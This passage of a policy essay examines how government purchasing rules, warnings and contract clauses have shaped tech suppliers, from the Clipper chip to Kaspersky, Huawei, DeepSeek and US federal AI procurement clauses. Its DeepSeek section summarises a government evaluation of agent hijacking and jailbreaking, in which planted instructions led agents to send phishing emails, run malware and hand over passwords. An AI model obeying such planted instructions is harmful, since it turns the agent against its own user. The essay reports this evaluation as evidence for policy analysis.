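- A Clipper device could use the new encryption only with another device that accepted escrow. If agencies and their contractors bought Clipper telephones, anyone who wanted secure calls with them would have a reason to buy one too.

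AT&T recalled its original model when the government announced Clipper, and it briefly seemed that every customer would get the chip. But AT&T soon sold versions with and without it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that government customers bought most of the Clipper-only model. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 devices of all types. At roughly $1,000 each, they brought in perhaps $10 million to $15 million over three years, a tiny sum for AT&T. The company's brochures didn't advertise the chip.

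A related card for computers, Fortezza, had a much bigger government customer. The NSA sought 750,000 cards for a Pentagon messaging system, and Netscape and Oracle announced that their software would support Fortezza. This let the companies sell to the Pentagon without making their other customers use the card.

Private buyers had little reason to want escrow. A company would have to trust government employees to guard the keys to its trade secrets, and a foreign government would be letting the US government listen in. Criminals had little apparent reason to choose a telephone that police had announced they could tap. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it freely. And Clipper required a special chip just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data with software alone.

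The design also had a flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that a user could keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The NSA had lent him the equipment and agreed to let him publish. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), only AT&T ever made a full product based on the system. AT&T canceled the device and eventually sold the division that made it, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. By late 1995 officials had moved on to a plan for escrow in exported software. NIST did not withdraw the Clipper standard until October 2015.

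### Why the results differed

The Orange Book counts as two cases in the table below, because C2 spread to private customers and the higher classes didn't.

| | C2 | B2 and above | GOSIP | Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What private buyers wanted | Logins, file permissions and logs | Rarely wanted labels | Networks that worked, on any protocol | Encryption without government keys |
| Could agencies avoid it? | Often, in practice | Yes, no general mandate | Yes, by buying OSI and not using it | Yes, it was voluntary |
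| Effect of technical change | Features outlasted individual products | Networks made labels harder to use | TCP/IP spread first | Software began to replace special chips |
| Public distrust | Little | Some, as a military standard | Little | Strong |
| Reached private customers? | Widely | Hardly | Little | Hardly |

The government's share of purchases doesn't explain well why some features spread and others didn't. The same government was buying computers when C2 spread and when the higher classes failed, and several other governments also backed GOSIP. Agencies were the main customers in the small market for Clipper-only telephones, but private buyers still didn't follow. A small share may explain, as Lipner argues, why officials couldn't force an unwanted feature on everyone.

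Waivers and loopholes clearly hurt GOSIP, since they let agencies keep using what they had. But agencies ignored the C2 directive too, and C2 features still spread. Stricter enforcement of GOSIP would have put more OSI equipment into federal offices, but it would not have made OSI cheaper for a private company that already had TCP/IP.

Rules that named a particular technology fared worse when technology changed quickly. GOSIP and Clipper each committed the government to one design, which a cheaper alternative then overtook. C2 described what a system should do, so a company could meet the same requirement again in its next product. The speed of change can't be the whole explanation, though, because the higher Orange Book classes also left companies some choice of design, and products that met them still had few buyers.

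Distrust probably did a great deal of damage to Clipper, but Clipper had so many other problems that it might have failed even if the public had trusted the NSA completely. A mandate can fail without arousing distrust, as GOSIP did.

Agreement between public and private demand is the explanation that best fits all four columns. It risks being circular, because poor sales can be taken as proof that nobody wanted a product. But some of the evidence on demand predates the rules. Companies were buying access-control software in the 1970s, TCP/IP was already in wide use before August 1990, and AT&T had planned a telephone without escrow. Cost is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most vendors could add C2 features to an existing system, while the higher classes could require a redesign, so C2 may have spread as much because it was cheap as because customers wanted it.

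If shared demand is the main explanation, a purchasing rule can mostly speed up or standardize a change that private customers would soon have asked for. An AI rule that made a developer give officials access to private customers' conversations would resemble Clipper more than C2.

Three cases can't establish any of this firmly. There is no comparison group of similar computer markets that the government left alone, and five explanations are too many to separate with so few outcomes. Much of the testimony comes from engineers who took part, often on the side that won. The cases are also well known partly because two of them failed publicly, and a different selection would make purchasing look more effective. For example, five companies competed to design the secure government telephone that AT&T drew on for its 1992 device, three went on to make it, and the price of a secure telephone fell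 from more than $10,000 to about $2,000, according to the National Academies.

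## Official warnings and public lists

Each of those mandates described a kind of product that any company was free to build, but governments also single out suppliers by name. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek have met official disfavor in countries where private customers could still use their products. The European Union has taken a milder approach with AI developers by publishing a list of those that have signed its code of practice, which also shows who hasn't signed.

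### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and it often sends suspicious ones back to its maker for analysis. US officials worried about giving that access to Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow. GSA removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors in July 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). In September the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any Kaspersky products and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to begin after 90 days. The order didn't cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, according to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA's *BOD 17-01*, and private sales stayed legal.

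The Moscow Times (2017) reported that DHS feared the Russian government could exploit the software's access to federal systems, "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". By that reasoning, Kaspersky was a risk even if it was honest. DHS let affected companies submit information and ask for a review, but information about the software could not change the Russian government's power over Kaspersky. Congress wrote a similar exclusion into law in December 2017.

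Kaspersky launched what it called a Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after the order. In May 2018 it announced that it would store and process much of its customers' data in Zurich. Fortune (2018) reported that an outside organization would review Kaspersky's source code and monitor its employees' access to the data. Kaspersky (2020) announced in November 2020 that it had finished the move for customers in Europe, the United States, Canada and much of the Asia-Pacific region. By then it had also commissioned an audit from a Big Four accounting firm and set up centers where customers could inspect its code.

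Private customers got these changes too, so they count as a spillover. The timing suggests that the American order did much to prompt them, although Kaspersky also faced press reports that Russian spies had used its software, which private customers read as well. The changes affected where the data went and who could check the code, but Kaspersky's antivirus still needed deep access to customers' computers, and the company still had its headquarters in Moscow.

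The changes didn't win back the US government. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and other cybersecurity products in the United States. The ban ended the soft pressure there, since Kaspersky could no longer keep private American customers by reassuring them.

### The German warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued its warning about Kaspersky's products on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BSI reasoned that a Russian software company might attack its customers' systems, willingly or under compulsion, or be used to attack them without its knowledge. It had no proof of a concrete threat from Kaspersky's products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), which put the company's German market share at probably around 10 percent. The law didn't specify how businesses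 had to respond to the warning, but an IT manager who kept the software and then suffered a break-in would have had to justify that decision.

Kaspersky immediately challenged the warning in court and lost. An administrative court in Cologne refused to block the warning on April 1, and a higher court in Münster upheld that decision on April 28, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. The company could not appeal further in those proceedings, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. In June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint because the company hadn't yet tried every other remedy, B2B Cyber Security reported. These were all urgent proceedings, which judges decide quickly without a full trial.

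The warning was still in force almost four years later, in January 2026, when Michels, Kaspersky's head of public affairs in Europe, demanded in *Kaspersky-Warnung* that BSI withdraw it. The company cited a new audit of how it develops and releases antivirus updates, a renewed security certificate for its data handling, and an Austrian study in which it met or exceeded industry benchmarks on 57 of 60 criteria. It also argued that no security incident had confirmed the agency's fears. A new German law requires BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger.

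Michels quotes minutes of a December 2025 meeting of BSI's leaders, which Kaspersky had obtained under freedom of information law. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it. One department head argued that the facts hadn't changed and that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason. The agency's vice president agreed that the grounds for the warning still applied. Kaspersky chose these extracts to help its case, but they suggest that the audits had little influence on the officials who prevailed. An audit can show that nobody has tampered with the software so far, but BSI was worried about what Moscow might order later.

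It is unclear how many customers Kaspersky lost. Michels estimated the damage to the company and its partners in the high hundreds of millions, but he was threatening to sue for compensation at the time. Kaspersky claimed 250,000 corporate clients in 2020 and, more recently, "nearly 200,000 organizations". If those figures count the same thing, it lost about a fifth of its business customers. The war, the German warning and the American sales ban all came between the two counts, so it's impossible to say how much of the loss the warning caused.

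### What British inspectors found at Huawei

Britain objected to specific faults in Huawei's products and had a centre that could check whether the company fixed them. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement with the government. Huawei owns it through a subsidiary, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, decides which products it examines. In 2020 it had 39 staff, and permanent employees needed the same security clearance as intelligence service staff. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre's work each year.

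In late 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board's next report, in March 2019, described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security competence, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The South China Morning Post reported that the board blamed the defects on poor basic engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

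The 2020 report was also critical of Huawei. Inspectors had found many more vulnerabilities than in 2018, including one of "national significance" that probably arose because Huawei's programmers hadn't followed the company's own coding rules, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. A rising count can also mean that inspectors are getting better at finding vulnerabilities. But Converge Digest reported that the board had not yet seen anything to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its improvement program.

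Progress on individual faults was much better. Huawei's equipment relied on an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support, and in 2018 the Oversight Board and British phone companies had told Huawei that this could not continue. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with 17 percent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35 percent during 2020. A further 23 percent reached the end of their supported life that year, which left 25 percent to fix.

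Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the center reported in 2020, and it rewrote some bad code that had exposed home broadband equipment to attack. Inspectors had long wanted to confirm that the source code they examined was the code running in British networks. The company did this for eight product versions and committed to doing so for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

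Yet the board saw "no overall improvement" during 2020 in the quality of Huawei's engineering. The center was still finding the same kinds of problem in new places. Engineers can rewrite a faulty piece of code in a few months, but changing how thousands of programmers work takes years and costs far more. This was an early assessment, made about two years into the five-year program. No later one is public because the government has not published the annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom.

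American sanctions, rather than the inspectors' findings, led Britain to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on the company, which threatened its supply of chips. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer be sure of checking some of the redesigned products properly. In July it advised phone companies to stop buying them, and ministers announced that they would remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. Better code would not have prevented this, but Huawei kept making repairs for the rest of the year, probably because the phone companies still had to run the equipment they had bought, and perhaps because it hoped to sell them other products.

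Some of the repairs probably helped customers outside Britain, because a company that rewrites faulty code has little reason to keep selling the old version elsewhere. But Huawei's promise about matching source code applied only to products sold in Britain, so it was more like the government editions that cloud companies sell.

### Chinese AI models

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Within weeks Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas, had barred its app from government devices. Officials mostly cited the risk to data, since the app sends what users type to servers in China. The bans did not apply to private use, and they did little about the downloadable version, which a company can run on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek.

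The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published a much more detailed criticism that September. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

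| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1, its best model overall | The best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | V3.1 | One model cost 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey | Average of the leading models tested |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests | 8% |
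| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Comparison group |

In an agent hijacking test, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse.

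A developer could work on all of these faults, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, saying the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." If the objection is that DeepSeek is foreign, the company can't address it by training its next model to resist jailbreaks.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in a blog post that CAISI's evaluation had found no backdoor or hidden data transfer and had presented weaker safety training as a security threat. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, because it tests rival countries' models while helping to advance American leadership in AI. Its cost figure depends on which American model a buyer would otherwise have chosen. CAISI could fairly reply that it included an American model with downloadable weights, gpt-oss, and that a hijacked agent does the same damage to its user regardless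 of who trained it. I would give the hijacking result the most weight, because it measures a harm to the customer and has nothing to do with politics.

DeepSeek's models continued to spread despite the warnings. NIST reports that downloads from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, although a large increase was to be expected in the year DeepSeek became famous. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by August 2026 companies from Silicon Valley to Europe were using DeepSeek and other Chinese models for some of their work. The German manufacturer Siemens was building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software. The company Lindy reportedly cut its running costs by about 95 percent when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek's V4. This is compatible with CAISI's finding on cost, because the cheaper American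 model in that finding may not have been the expensive one Lindy replaced.

Huxiu's article, a reprinted legal blog, is a fairly weak source for the scale of this shift, but its explanation is plausible. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026, European companies saw that they could lose an American supplier overnight. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded. The withdrawal order may therefore have sent customers toward models that another US agency was advising against.

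DeepSeek doesn't appear to have attributed any change in a later model to CAISI's findings. Its models weren't becoming steadily more secure before those findings, since R1-0528 was the most secure of the three and V3.1 was newer. Running the same attacks on each later version could show whether security improved after September 2025, but an improvement might only mean that business customers had started to complain about hijacked agents.

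DeepSeek changed its service for South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns about how it handled personal data. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads of its app there. It then revised its privacy policy and stopped sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but did not change the model itself. The app returned in April. The regulator had legal backing and had named faults that DeepSeek could correct in weeks.

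### The EU's list of signatories

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

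A company that signs the code gets an easier relationship with its regulator, the European Commission. The Commission will mainly check whether the company is following the code, and promised not to treat early gaps as broken commitments if the company was acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

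Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of demands that went beyond the AI Act (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). xAI called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Google agreed to sign but warned that the code and the act might slow AI development in Europe (Google, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*).

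There is little sign that buyers assume the worst of developers missing from the list, as they should under the unravelling argument. Signing requires little at first, and a company can withdraw at any time, so a signature proves less than a passed test would. Meta's reasons for staying out are also public, because Kaplan announced them. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight small ones have since come off the list and one has been added, but no well-known developer has joined or left.

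In July 2026 Meta did sign a different EU code, on labeling AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026) notes that the two codes cover different duties and that Meta still had not signed the general-purpose one, so this was not a reversal. Signatories to the labeling code promise, among other things, to mark AI-generated images in two machine-readable ways and to offer a free detection tool. Meta announced its decision five days before labeling became a legal duty, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would be nearly $7 billion at its early 2026 revenue rate. About 190 organizations signed, according to Huxiu, but no major Chinese model developer did.

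The rules for general-purpose AI gained similar force on August 2, 2026, when the Commission became able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be meeting the requirements of the code's three chapters another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If Meta signs now, the threat of a fine will explain its decision better than embarrassment over a public list.

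Signatories have still faced questions from the Commission. In November it asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to verify developers' claims and object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

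### Faults a supplier can fix

The decision rule for a profit-seeking supplier assumed that complying would win the government's approval. After a warning, the supplier can't be sure of that. If *q* is the chance that a change will restore approval, it should make the change only when

*q*(*G* + *P*) > *C* + *L*

In the worked example, the developer stood to lose $120 million a year in profit from government business, and changing its main product would cost $20 million a year. Even if no private customer minded the change, it would be profitable only if it had a better than one-in-six chance of satisfying officials.

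A warning based on nationality brings *q* close to zero. Kaspersky still spent heavily on transparency, most likely because other customers and governments were deciding for themselves. Michels notes that Spain's national cryptology center approved some Kaspersky products for the "high" level of a catalog of security products, while Germany kept its warning. It makes sense for such a company to make changes that reassure undecided buyers, but those may not be the changes that would most reduce the danger officials have in mind.

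Huawei's record fits the same reasoning. Inspectors could confirm each repair, so the reward for making repairs was fairly certain. The reward for completely overhauling its engineering was distant and uncertain, and after July 2020 an overhaul could no longer save the company's 5G business in Britain.

A company that can fix a fault may still choose not to. Meta could sign the EU's code, and Anthropic could have avoided its supply chain risk designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The Huawei and DeepSeek cases also don't isolate the effect of a fixable complaint, because the governments involved had different leverage. Britain had resident inspectors at Huawei and South Korea had a privacy law, whereas CAISI could only publish its results. DeepSeek might also have responded to a named fault in its model if a regulator or a large customer had insisted.

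Officials could raise *q* by naming the fault, publishing the test and committing in advance to withdraw the warning when the product passes. CAISI's tests for hijacking and jailbreaking would suit this approach, since anyone can repeat them on a model with downloadable weights. Germany's six-month limit on warnings has a similar purpose, but BSI itself judges whether its warning is still justified.

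## What AI contract rules demand and whether buyers can check

A contract lets officials name the faults they care about, and the tests they will use, before they spend any money. Under US purchasing rules for AI, agencies have mostly asked developers for documents, although the newest rules also let agencies test a model themselves.

### Federal guidance in 2024 and 2025

In autumn 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-18, its first detailed guidance on buying AI. It focused on systems that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that screens benefit claims. An agency buying such a system was supposed to get enough information from the supplier to assess the risks itself. If the system generated text or images, the agency also had to ask how the developer had trained and tested it, including any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. A developer could meet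 most of these demands by handing over records of work it had already done.

The memo began applying to requests for bids on March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced it eleven days later, so hardly any developers could have changed a model because of it.

The replacement, M-25-22, told agencies to favor American AI, avoid dependence on a single supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before using it if it is "high-impact", meaning that it largely determines decisions with serious consequences for people. Agencies often can't see a commercial model's weights or training data, so the memo lets staff test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. This leaves the testing to the agency, while the developer mainly has to provide access, protect the data and supply some paperwork.

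In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models agencies buy. A model must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and it must be a neutral tool that doesn't slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

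That exception gives developers an easy way to comply. The order directed OMB to let them do so by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It also directed OMB to avoid demanding model weights and acknowledged that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A supplier that broke the principles and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time would have to pay the agency's costs of removing the model.

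OMB's guidance on the order, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. Agencies had to ask for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card or similar summary of how the developer built and tested the model
- instructions for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large developers already published the first three, and most chatbots already had a button for reporting a bad answer. An agency could ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or an account of what the developer did during training. But the basic requirement was so close to commercial practice that a developer could meet it without changing its model.

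### The March draft and the ban on refusals

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. GSA published its first draft clause five days before that deadline, and it went well beyond the four documents.

GSA proposed a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand. Under that license, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but the supplier would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply.

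Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, which changes its weights. They can also run a separate filter that blocks some requests or answers, or suspend customers who break the usage policy. The draft would have made suppliers switch off such filters and stop enforcing the policy against agencies, but apparently let them keep refusals the model had learned in training. The two sentences aren't fully consistent, since developers often train refusals to match their policies, and agencies and suppliers would probably have argued about whether a given refusal was trained behavior or policy enforcement.

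GSA was therefore asking for a separate government configuration (the third rung of the ladder), while private customers would have kept the filtered version. The draft also let an agency and a supplier renegotiate the license in individual orders, except for the terms on neutrality and government testing.

### From March to October

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
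| Refusals under supplier policy | Banned | Ban removed | No sign of its return |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Own benchmarks, kept secret | Secret unless used to justify a penalty for bias | Right to run its own benchmarks kept |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
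| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Foreign and open models | Foreign components banned | US-controlled models preferred | Some terms waived for fully open models |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Four roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

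By June, GSA had dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that their law firm had listed these terms in March among the most significant practical concerns for contractors using commercial AI. The digital rights group EFF, which filed joint comments with three other organizations, also objected, warning that companies would have to disable their safety guardrails whenever these got in the way of a government request. Removing the ban satisfied both EFF, which wanted to keep the safeguards, and suppliers, who wanted to keep control of their products.

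The new license covered only the work in the contract. Unless the contract specified otherwise, it also covered only the model's "commercially available features", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). In three months, GSA went from demanding a less restricted version of each model to accepting, by default, the version that private customers use.

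The neutrality term, by contrast, became stricter at first. In March a contractor had to make commercial efforts to ensure neutrality, but by June it had to ensure it. The June draft no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion, but it listed the ways a supplier might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by citing its developer's commercial practices.

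A coalition of government suppliers replied that contractors working with someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, speakers at GSA's public listening session in July complained that the principles lacked objective benchmarks or standard measurements, and some thought that ill-defined neutrality rules threatened free expression.

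In October GSA dropped most of the neutrality language. The contractor now has to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, Will reports. The word "train" makes this one of the few terms in the clause that could affect how a developer builds the model it gives everyone. But every leading developer already works to make its model answer factual questions correctly, so a contractor could cite that ordinary work as its reasonable effort.

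Tillipman, the procurement scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and took it as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the July 2025 order still binds GSA, and agencies can still ask contractors for documents and testing methods tied to the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, worried that officials could apply that label to any content they disliked.

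### How much suppliers changed the clause

Several October revisions closely match commenters' requests. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA limited the flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. Speakers at the listening session had called the duty to report any known breach of the clause too broad. The October version requires notice only of a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Tillipman had proposed a three-part test at the same session for deciding when records of how officials use AI deserve protection, and the final definition uses nearly the same criteria.

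The June draft had already replaced the ban on foreign components with an instruction that contractors maximize their use of models under US control. It allowed incidental foreign parts that created no risk of foreign control. In the spring, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had argued that even American companies rely on overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source software written by people in many countries.

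GSA's own account supports the view that comments led to changes, which a match in timing or wording alone wouldn't prove. A spokesperson told Will that the agency was "integrating stakeholder feedback" to reduce burdens and make the clause more workable commercially. The court fight over Anthropic may also have contributed. The court suspended the measures against the company about a week before comments on the first draft closed, and GSA had good reason to avoid starting a similar fight with every supplier at once.

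GSA did not grant all of the suppliers' requests. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA refused, kept the seven-day notice period that some speakers had called unworkable, and gave itself the right to suspend a model at any time. The October clause also expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft had exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors.

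Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, usually without knowing who uses them. A contractor that builds a service on such a model may have no contract with its developer, and so no way to pass down any terms. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called passing terms down to these developers unworkable, and the software industry group BSA complained that contractors can't make requirements "flow up" to the companies that train the models. The October clause doesn't require contractors to pass down the terms on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and training data, but this exemption doesn't cover models that are only open-weight.

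Few of the best-known open models qualify as fully open. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data and code, while DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss do not. The exemption applies mostly to research models. Contractors using Qwen are still subject to the terms on foreign control.

This lobbying makes the clause weaker evidence of government leverage. Suppliers removed or softened many of the terms they disliked before the clause took effect, so if they comply with the rest, they may be doing what they were already willing to do.

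### Notice when a model changes

AI developers replace models often, so an agency may check one version and end up using another. The clause therefore calls for the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side before the old one is withdrawn. The minimum is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

Commercial customers can already get more than 30 days' notice. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. The 30-day rule requires nothing new from a developer on a schedule like that, though it does require a reseller to pass the access on. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to forward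 the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model once it is available.

Contractors must also give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias in its answers or makes it less truthful. They must describe the change, its purpose, how they evaluated it and the harm they found. Because the deadline depends on when the contractor identifies the change, the agency may already have been using the weaker model for some time, and a contractor that never looks for such changes will have nothing to report.

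The notice term serves private customers well, because a developer that discovers weaker safeguards in a shared model will find it hard to warn only one customer. Zava, who writes about AI for company managers, recommends that private buyers copy several of the clause's terms into their own contracts. A single blog post is weak evidence that companies will do so, but it suggests that private buyers could learn from the government what to ask for, a spillover that doesn't depend on the developer.

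### California, the cities and Europe

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which uses state purchasing to seek more safeguards from AI suppliers. It directs officials to recommend new certifications in which suppliers would explain their policies against illegal content (such as sexual images of children), harmful bias and civil rights violations. It also directs the state to make its own judgment when the federal government calls a supplier a supply chain risk, so a company in Anthropic's position could keep its Californian customers.

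A certification of this kind is a self-attestation unless the state pays someone to check it. The company must still write down a position that it would have to defend after a scandal, and smaller suppliers may have to write a policy for the first time. For a leading developer, much of the work will be copying from documents it has already published.

The federal and Californian demands differ most clearly on bias. Suppose a developer sells a hiring assistant with a standing instruction to check whether its shortlists disadvantage any racial group. California would probably count the instruction as a safeguard. A federal official could call it an ideological judgment, at least if the user couldn't see it. The developer can easily satisfy both governments by writing two system prompts. Disagreements between governments about how a model should behave therefore give developers more reason to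 offer separate editions and less reason to change the underlying model.

GSA's early drafts would also have required contractors to disclose whether they had configured a model to comply with "non-U.S. federal government" rules. That phrase might mean only the rules of foreign governments, or those of any body other than the US federal government, including California. Disclosure alone would be a small burden, but a supplier might reasonably have wondered how officials meant to use the answers.

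American cities have less bargaining power than California. In 2023, San José led the creation of the GovAI Coalition so that local governments could ask suppliers for the same things. Hundreds have since joined. The coalition's AI FactSheet is a short form on which a supplier describes a system's purpose, training data, test performance and biases, and when it is likely to work badly. The coalition also offers a template agreement to attach to contracts.

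A shared form saves suppliers work because they can fill it in once and send it to every city. It also lets officials compare products line by line. But the supplier still chooses which test results to report, and few cities have the staff to repeat the tests. A license-plate reader that is 98 percent accurate in the supplier's own trial may do much worse on a wet night, and the city will find out only if it counts the errors.

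The European Union's model contract clauses for AI, which an expert group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025, require more. They are based on standard terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. The full version, for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, requires suppliers to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and cooperate with audits. Suppliers must also help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected. A shorter version covers other systems.

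These clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to a contract that covers price, liability and other terms. They suit a city that commissions a system to detect welfare fraud better than one that buys 200 chatbot subscriptions on the developer's standard terms. Much of the full version also repeats duties that the AI Act imposes, so it would be hard to tell whether a supplier's documentation exists because of the contract or the statute. The right to an audit is the most useful addition, if the buyer can afford one.

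### How public bodies buy AI in practice

Rules about contract terms have no effect when a buyer gets AI without negotiating a contract. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that AI often reached city departments without going through conventional procurement. A purchase might cost too little to trigger a formal review. A supplier might offer a free trial or add an AI feature to software the city already had.

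The last of these routes is especially hard to police. A city might review its document software carefully in 2022, then receive a writing assistant in an automatic update two years later, under terms written without AI in mind. GSA's decision to cover AI-enabled productivity tools addresses this problem in federal contracts that include the clause.

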